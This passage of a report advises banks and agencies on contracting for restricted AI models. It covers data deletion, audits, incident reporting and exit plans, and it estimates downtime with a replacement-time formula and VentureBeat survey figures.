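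The clause also covers "Government Usage Context", which most confidentiality terms miss. It defines this as records that result from the government's use of the model and reveal how the government works or what its priorities are. Suppose a bank's red team sends 4,000 requests about one payment protocol in a week. Even if the vendor deletes the text of every request, it could infer from their number and timing where the bank thinks it is weak. A private customer could copy this definition almost unchanged.

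When the contract ends, GSA requires the contractor to permanently delete the government's data and anything derived from it, including retrained weights, search indexes and backups, and to document the deletion. Zava recommends checking the format of that record before signing, since a certificate that lists only uploaded files leaves out most of what an AI project creates.

Audit rights are harder to negotiate. A vendor with thousands of customers will not want each of them inspecting its offices, and one customer's inspection might expose another's data. DORA lets the two sides agree on other forms of assurance where an audit would affect other clients' rights. Banks may also share auditors. Most customers will receive a report from an independent auditor.

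The customer should first check the report's scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), written for auditors of AI developers, call for an independent assessment at least once a year that includes the systems for training and deploying models. The auditor should also check that the developer has fixed earlier problems and recorded what changed between versions. But a report limited to that scope could have missed the office software through which Cathedral entered Anthropic's systems. A customer whose contact details and project notes are stored in that software has reason to ask for wider coverage.

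Lists of fourth parties have a similar gap. GSA's definition of a subcontractor depends on whether the company handles government data. That works well for protecting data, but it might have left out the contractor whose employee's credentials let strangers use Mythos Preview, because that contractor evaluated models and may never have touched a customer's files. A partner in a restricted programme should ask the vendor for a list of the companies that handle the partner's data and another of the companies that can use the model. The vendor may refuse to name the companies on the second list for security reasons, but it could still say how many there are and how it checks them.

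### Staff, incidents and leaving

Terms on staff conduct are the easiest for the customer to win, because it controls access to the site. The contract should cover the site rules and what engineers may tell their employer, including about breaches of the usage policy. The two companies can agree on one named person at each to receive such reports. If the work is classified, the vendor's named person also needs a clearance.

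The contract should also settle who owns what the engineers write. The vendor will want to keep the tools it brought and reuse general methods, and GSA's clause protects a contractor's existing material. The customer needs a permanent right to use and change everything built for it, including the model's instructions. Otherwise it could lose the right to run its own connecting software when it loses access to the model.

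GSA gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. That is too slow for a European bank, which must send its supervisor a first report within 24 hours of becoming aware of a major incident. The bank should ask the vendor for a short warning within 24 hours and a fuller account later. Vendors resist early reports partly because the first facts are often wrong, so the contract should say that the warning is not an admission of fault.

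Help on exit should include a fixed number of staff days at an agreed price, and the contract should expressly allow engineers to help the customer move to a competitor. They will be reluctant, and a few may do it badly, but they can at least explain what each service account does. The vendor will almost certainly not hand over a restricted model's weights, and its financial liability will probably be capped. Even GSA capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order when the termination was the contractor's fault.

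### The exit plan

A contract may cover some of the losses when a model becomes unavailable, but staff still have to do the work the next morning. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), a free form based on the European rules, calls for a separate plan for each contract that supports a critical function, with a log of tests and step-by-step instructions for starting the exit. The template is commercial, but one plan per contract is sensible because two models in the same bank may need quite different replacements.

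Each exit plan needs an owner who is employed by the customer and has the authority to switch off the model and pay for a replacement. It also needs a deputy, since a suspension can come on a Friday evening, as the June one did. An embedded engineer can help write the plan but should not own it, because the customer may lose both the engineer and the model on the same day.

The fallback might be another vendor's model, an open model on the customer's computers or an older program. The customer should send it a small share of real work all the time, perhaps 5%. Staff then learn its weaknesses before they have to rely on it, and they will find an expired password or broken connection within days. This costs money, and the fallback's answers may be worse, so the customer should start with tasks that a person checks anyway.

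The customer should keep everything a replacement needs in ordinary files on its own systems, including the model's instructions, the connecting code, the test questions, the marking rules and the old model's answers. Storing the tests with a vendor creates another dependency. Zava notes that OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of Evals, its testing service, for 30 November 2026, the same day Anthropic was due to retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team using Evals to choose a successor to that model would have had to replace both at once.

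Switching models can take work even when the customer's files are portable. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), Ben Kus, technology chief of the file-storage company Box, says that engineers shape their software around the model they start with, and that a new one may act differently. Box therefore tests each model together with the code that surrounds it. PayPal decided to do less fine-tuning, partly because it had to repeat the work for every new model. A customer that lets embedded engineers retrain a restricted model should keep the training examples, although it may still need weeks to use them on another model.

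A manual procedure is the last resort, and staff have to practise it. Suppose a bank's model summarises 400 suspicious payments a day, and its staff can manage 150 by hand. After 30 days without the model, the bank will have 7,500 unread cases. If the restored system can handle 600 a day, it can clear 200 old cases a day on top of the new ones, so the backlog will last more than five weeks. The procedure should therefore specify which payments staff read first, and a senior employee should approve that order before a crisis.

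The customer also has to notice when the model is no longer available. After the June suspension, Mayur Upadhyaya of APIContext advised companies to keep checking that their most important transactions are still going through. This is better than checking only whether the model responds, because a tool can receive an answer from a substitute model and still do the job badly.

Once or twice a year, the owner should switch the model off without warning the team and time how long the work takes to recover. The vendor's engineers should stay out of it, or the drill will measure their skill rather than the team's. The first attempt will probably go poorly, so it may be wise to start with a one-hour outage on a quiet afternoon.

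### How long a replacement takes

In October 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the application around it. Of that group, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond switching the model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Another 13% said it took almost no effort.

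Even after this work, the new model matched or beat the old one for only 55% of the group. The other 45% either had to rework the application after performance fell or went back to the original model. A customer whose access has been suspended can't go back, so it would have to keep reworking the application or accept worse results.

These percentages are imprecise. *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that VentureBeat's June surveys in the same series each had between 101 and 157 self-selected respondents. If the October survey had about 100 respondents, about 47 of them had replaced a model. Random variation alone would then give a range of about 57% to 83% for the 70% figure and about 22% to 50% for the 36% figure. Self-selection could bias the results further in either direction. For example, people who had a difficult replacement may be more willing to respond.

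The survey also had no questions specifically about restricted models or sudden suspensions. Many of these companies presumably chose when to switch and could keep the old model running while they worked, which would make switching easier than in an emergency. But people work faster when a system is down, and managers who would normally want every test completed may accept a rougher replacement. The survey shows that changing one line of code is not usually enough. A particular bank cannot use it to predict how long its own replacement will take, so the bank needs a drill.

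Engineering may not be the slowest part of switching models. In the earlier example, one reviewer would take almost three working weeks to mark the 686 answers the bank needed from its new model. An agency that must also clear a new supplier for secret work could wait much longer.

### Counting the days without service

The number of days a customer goes without service depends on its replacement time, R, and the notice it receives, N, both in days:

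Days without service = R − N, or zero if N is greater than R

If a replacement takes 30 days and the model disappears without notice, the customer has thirty days uncovered. Some other combinations are:

| Situation | Replacement time | Notice | Days uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden order, no preparation | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Sudden order, tested fallback | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Major new version with GSA's minimum overlap | 45 | 30 | 15 |
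| Retirement with the notice Anthropic gave for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 61 | 0 |

The replacement times are invented, but the 61 days are the period Zava reports between Anthropic's notice on 30 September and the planned retirement on 30 November. A customer with that much notice could finish a month's work and still have a month for delays.

If the vendor's notice sits for ten days in the inbox of an employee who has left, a 30-day notice period leaves only 20 days to act. The contract should therefore require the vendor to send notices to a shared address that several people read.

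The formula also assumes that the old model never comes back. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, so a customer that began a 30-day replacement on the first day would have gone 19 days without service rather than 30. But because nobody knew in advance that the suspension would be so short, the customer would have had to start the work, and might have paid for most of a replacement it no longer needed. A tested fallback avoids much of that expense because the customer can wait a few weeks before deciding whether to make the change permanent.

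Shortening the replacement time is usually a better use of effort than negotiating longer notice. A bank might spend months persuading its vendor to extend the notice period from 30 days to 60. The extension would help with model retirements and commercial disputes, but not with an order that takes effect the same evening. Cutting the replacement time from 30 days to two would help in all three situations.

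### Which processes may depend on a restricted model

A process depends on a model if it stops, or becomes unacceptably slow or poor, when the model is gone. For each such process, the customer should decide how long the work can stop before serious harm results. The customer should let a process depend on a restricted model only if an unannounced drill, run without the vendor's help, has shown that the customer can restore acceptable service within that time.

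The customer should assume it could lose access to the restricted model without notice, because a government order may take effect immediately. An acceptable replacement service can come from another model or from people working by hand. It need not match the restricted model, but it has to handle urgent cases.

A company that uses a restricted model to attack its own network every quarter could probably postpone the exercise for two months, so it can depend on the model if it can arrange a human testing team within 30 days. The bank with 400 suspicious payments a day might tolerate only a few days' delay, but switching to another model would take a month. It can still use the restricted model if its staff can start reading payments by hand the next morning and the 150 they can read each day are enough to cover the urgent ones. If 250 are urgent, the bank needs more trained readers or a faster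 fallback before it uses the model.

A system that decides in seconds whether to block a payment can hardly stop. It should depend on a restricted model only if another system runs alongside it and can take over automatically. For most banks, it would be simpler to leave that decision to an ordinary program and use the restricted model to look for weaknesses in that program.

A European bank must also comply with DORA, so it needs the required contract terms even if its drill succeeds. The rule also does not cover a model that stays available but behaves badly. No fallback will solve the problem of a model that can change a water company's pump settings without a person checking them.

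The model can still supplement a process that fails the test. A security team might use Mythos to find flaws that its usual scanners miss, while keeping the scanners running and its staff in practice. If access ends, the team will find fewer flaws but can carry on working. The team should repeat the drill at least once a year, because the scanners' licences may lapse or the only person who can interpret their reports may leave.
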